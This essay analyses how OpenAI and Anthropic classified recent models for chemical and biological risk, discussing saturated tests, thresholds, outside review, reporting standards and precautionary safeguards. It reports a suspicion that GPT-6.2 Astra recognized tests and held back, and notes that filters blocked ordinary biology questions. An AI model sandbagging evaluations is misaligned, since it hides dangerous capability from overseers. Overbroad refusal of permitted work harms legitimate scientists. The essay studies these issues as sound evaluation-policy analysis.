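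Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and expected it to most benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars. This is fairly good evidence that the agent helped trained people, but weaker evidence about the novices High is meant to cover.

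OpenAI chose High anyway, arguing that small increases add up. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, and the standard error of the difference between any two models is 4 points. No model will look clearly better than the one before it, because each gap is only 0.75 standard errors. After five releases, the total gain is 15 points, or 3.75 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. A developer that compares each new model only with its predecessor could therefore pass a threshold without noticing.

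The argument is sound, but it doesn't show which release crossed the threshold. It would have applied almost as well to o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High three months earlier. To find which release crossed it, a developer has to compare each model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's definition of High includes one, the tools of 2021, but none of the July tests compared people who had the agent with people who had only those tools.

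Three weeks later, OpenAI put GPT-5 in the same category, again as a precaution, but this time it also stressed organizational readiness. That reason would hold even if GPT-5 were no more capable than o3, because a company that expects a later model to reach High can use an earlier one to test its filters and monitoring. This is a good reason to turn on safeguards early, but it makes the classification harder to interpret, since outsiders can't tell how much of it reflects GPT-5's capabilities and how much is preparation for the next model.

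### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

A year later, OpenAI had published a threshold for each of its tests. It reported that GPT-6 Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four High tests and should therefore count as High, as a precaution.

Despite that count, the September results added little to the case for High. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI treated its refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI suspected that this test and TroubleshootingBench were saturated. On the remaining test, in virology, o3 had already passed the threshold in 2025. Still, the September results gave OpenAI no reason to withdraw the classification.

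OpenAI wrote that further laboratory trials with people might change the conclusion, but it didn't say what result would be enough. Without a rule set in advance, if a trial found that the model gave little help, one reader could argue for dropping the safeguards and another could ask for a longer trial with a newer model.

OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model fell short of the thresholds on all four of the newer design tests. It gives a model the stricter classification at High because the tests can't rule out the danger at that level, but it believes the tests for Critical still can. These positions are consistent if the Critical tests can reliably rule out the danger, but OpenAI called the thresholds for the three newest tests difficult to set and expects to change them.

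In November, OpenAI classified both versions of GPT-6.2 as High for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This time the outside testers disagreed. According to thezvi's summary, Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the new Astra was weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI's own tests showed little change.

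thezvi's best guess was that the model had recognized the tests and held back, whether or not it did so deliberately. OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. But there are duller explanations. OpenAI had also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, which can lower a score, and Sequitur may simply have measured a skill that improved more than the others. The published results can't distinguish between these.

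The possibility that a model deliberately underperforms matters much more for Critical than for High. A model that holds back could still be classified as High, because OpenAI already applies that level without proof. The case against Critical depends on low scores, which an underperforming model would also produce. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists deliberate underperformance among the areas where the company was still developing threat models and tests.

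### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic also sets a different burden of proof for each threshold. For known weapons, it wrote in June 2026 that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For novel weapons, it weighed the evidence on both sides and decided that the model was near the threshold but had not crossed it. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

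The strongest evidence for CB-2 was the crop-protection exercise, in which general biologists using the model did better overall than plant-disease specialists using it. Anthropic also cited a test in which models predicted which altered virus shells would assemble properly. Several older models did worse when given training data that could mislead them than they had with no data, while Mythos 5 stayed about as accurate. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. In the red-teaming, several experts said the model had done work that they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

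However, the model rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new. It tended to accept whatever plan a user gave it, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. It also underestimated how errors add up over a long program. These findings are consistent with the result on misleading data, because choosing a good method for a defined problem is different from deciding whether the whole project makes sense. CB-2 concerns teams that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist, who would be expected to do both.

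Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before release. Expert reviewers can recognize a familiar mistake on paper, but they find it harder to judge a design that departs from published work, so the lack of laboratory tests affects CB-2 more than CB-1. It could also hide errors, whether reviewers overrated a design or underrated it.

Users may be able to fix some of the model's weaknesses without waiting for a new model. Anthropic expected that better software and prompting could reduce how often the model invents citations and loses track of constraints in long sessions, so it wisely did not base its decision mainly on those weaknesses. Weak ideas and poor strategy are probably harder to fix this way.

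The wording of the CB-2 threshold also mattered. Anthropic had revised it only two weeks before publishing the decision. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to help expert teams, so a threshold based on the amount of help might well have led to the opposite decision.

Anthropic decided against a CB-2 classification but still added filters for advanced biology to Fable 5 and limited the full capabilities to vetted users. This is a reasonable way to handle a borderline case, and it reduces the harm a mistaken classification could do. But the filters don't protect against someone who steals the weights, and Anthropic kept its existing security controls, so whether the model has reached CB-2 still matters for that threat.

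In September, Anthropic reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. By then it had repeated the crop exercise, and the specialists had done slightly better, which weakened its strongest evidence for CB-2. In November, it decided against CB-2 again for Mythos 5.2.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

The outside reviewers who objected to the model's small computing budget on one task agreed with Anthropic's decision but were less satisfied with the evidence for it. Some of the expert panels that informed the decision may have had fewer than ten members. The reviewers asked for larger panels and for new automatic tests of the steps most likely to stop an attacker.

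Larger panels would reduce the effect of one unusually harsh or generous expert, but not of a mistake that all the experts share, such as overrating a plan because nobody has tried it. New automatic tests would be quicker to repeat, but testers would still have to show that a good score on them means a model can replace a specialist. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 again included long exercises with expert teams, so expert judgement has remained central.

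The reviewers' most serious objection was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the decision. Anthropic had METR test the model's ability to speed up AI research, but it disclosed no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The reviewers wanted, at a minimum, a third party to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. They pointed to a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk assessments as an example to follow.

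Outsiders had contributed to earlier decisions. For Mythos 5, a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte tested the model, and outside experts graded some of the exercises. But Anthropic chose the exercises, summarized the results and made the decision, so the judgement was not independent. Outside testing of OpenAI's models goes somewhat further, because SecureBio published its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio ran its own tests on the model, but a thorough check would also audit the private evidence behind OpenAI's classification.

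### What outsiders can check

Readers without private access depend on what the developer publishes. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what they need to know about a chemical or biological test. Its 28 items cover the test's relevance to a threat, how it was built and graded, the conditions under which the model was tested, the scores of models and people, and the developer's interpretation. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no test has to meet all 28.

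*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard.

| Report | Test | Applicable items met, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
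| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

All three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison doesn't show that they broke a promise. The scoring also involved judgement, and all three authors had helped write the standard. However, two of them scored most of the tests independently, and the group discussed any differences and invited the companies to object before publication. Counting the items met also gives each one equal weight, so a report could meet half of them and still omit the one fact that would change a reader's mind.

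That happened with o3. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks a single answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later used the version that requires every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI was deciding at the time of its report whether o3 had reached High, and anyone who relied on that report would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1. At least some of the "small increases" of 2025 may have looked small because the tests could no longer measure their full size.

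Google DeepMind's report had a different gap, because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the others. The comparison unfairly favors the model on the virology test, because the experts had taken the harder version. Still, readers need a rough idea of how people score to judge whether a model's improved score is worrying.

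None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI has since improved on some other points. Its report on GPT-6 Astra gives the number of questions and the threshold for each High test and, for three of the four tests, the number of experts who took them. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but the report still doesn't explain how many a model must pass to count as High, so readers can't tell whether two would have been enough.

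### How much secrecy the danger justifies

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of these tests private. Realistic questions about biological threats, and their marking schemes, could teach an attacker something. Publishing them could also put the answers into later models' training data and spoil the test. Details of how testers brought out a model's full ability might help people misuse the model, and might be commercially valuable.

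But these reasons don't justify most of the omissions for the long-form questions. Withholding the questions themselves is much easier to defend than withholding statistics about them. OpenAI could, without revealing anything about weapons, have published the number of questions, how often the autograder agreed with the expert, and why it set the threshold at 20%. Those facts would have let readers judge whether a high score was reliable and what it meant.

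Developers can also publish part of a sensitive item. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with the dangerous details removed, as OpenAI did in its 2024 trial. For methods too sensitive to print, they suggest giving everything to an independent third party, which could then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for such a statement when a developer withholds details for security reasons.

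The reliability of a third party's statement depends on the assessor's access and independence. An assessor that sees only a summary can confirm little more than the public can, and one that needs the developer's goodwill for its next contract may hesitate to criticize. Readers should therefore know what the assessor saw, who paid for the work and whether the developer could change the text, and disclosing this would not help an attacker.

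### Precaution after a test saturates

Precaution is a good response to saturation when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 20 times as much harm as applying safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent that harm. The developer should then apply them whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose again that testers think a model has a 10% chance of being able to help a novice, and that 95% of dangerous models would pass their test. How much the result should change the testers' estimate depends on how many harmless models would also pass.

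| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

In the first row, the decision depends on the test result, because only a pass puts the chance above 5%. In the second, the developer should apply safeguards whatever the result, so the test has become useless for this decision. A developer that waited for proof before acting could no longer get it from this test.

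The same reasoning works badly at the next threshold, where acting does more harm. OpenAI has committed to stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. If stopping did half as much harm as it would prevent, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of danger was above 50%, and both rows of the table are well below that. Weak evidence can justify filters as a precaution, but a decision to stop needs a test that can change people's minds, and no such test is widely accepted yet.

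Safeguards also hinder legitimate biology. When Fable 5 launched, thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. When people used Anthropic's programming interface, the system blocked flagged requests outright unless they had set up a replacement model. A block in the middle of a long automated analysis can ruin the whole run. Programs for vetted scientists help only people who know about them, apply and get approval.

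These drawbacks are easier to accept if the safeguards work, which a classification alone can't show. GPT-5.6 Sol was classified as High, yet it refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts in SecureBio's test. A developer that restricts biology answers as a precaution should publish how much dangerous help the restrictions stop and how much harmless work they block, so that people can judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

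Precaution has also made the High classification less informative. OpenAI applied it to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, and later to much stronger models. The classification has therefore saturated, much like the tests behind it, and no longer separates OpenAI's strongest models from its weaker ones. A model could become far more useful to an attacker and still be classified as High, because there is no level between High and Critical.

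OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6.2 report, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that it was developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat modeling and safeguards for Critical biological capability. If OpenAI publishes what performance in those scenarios would count as Critical before it tests the next model, outsiders could check its release decision against a rule that the results could not have influenced.
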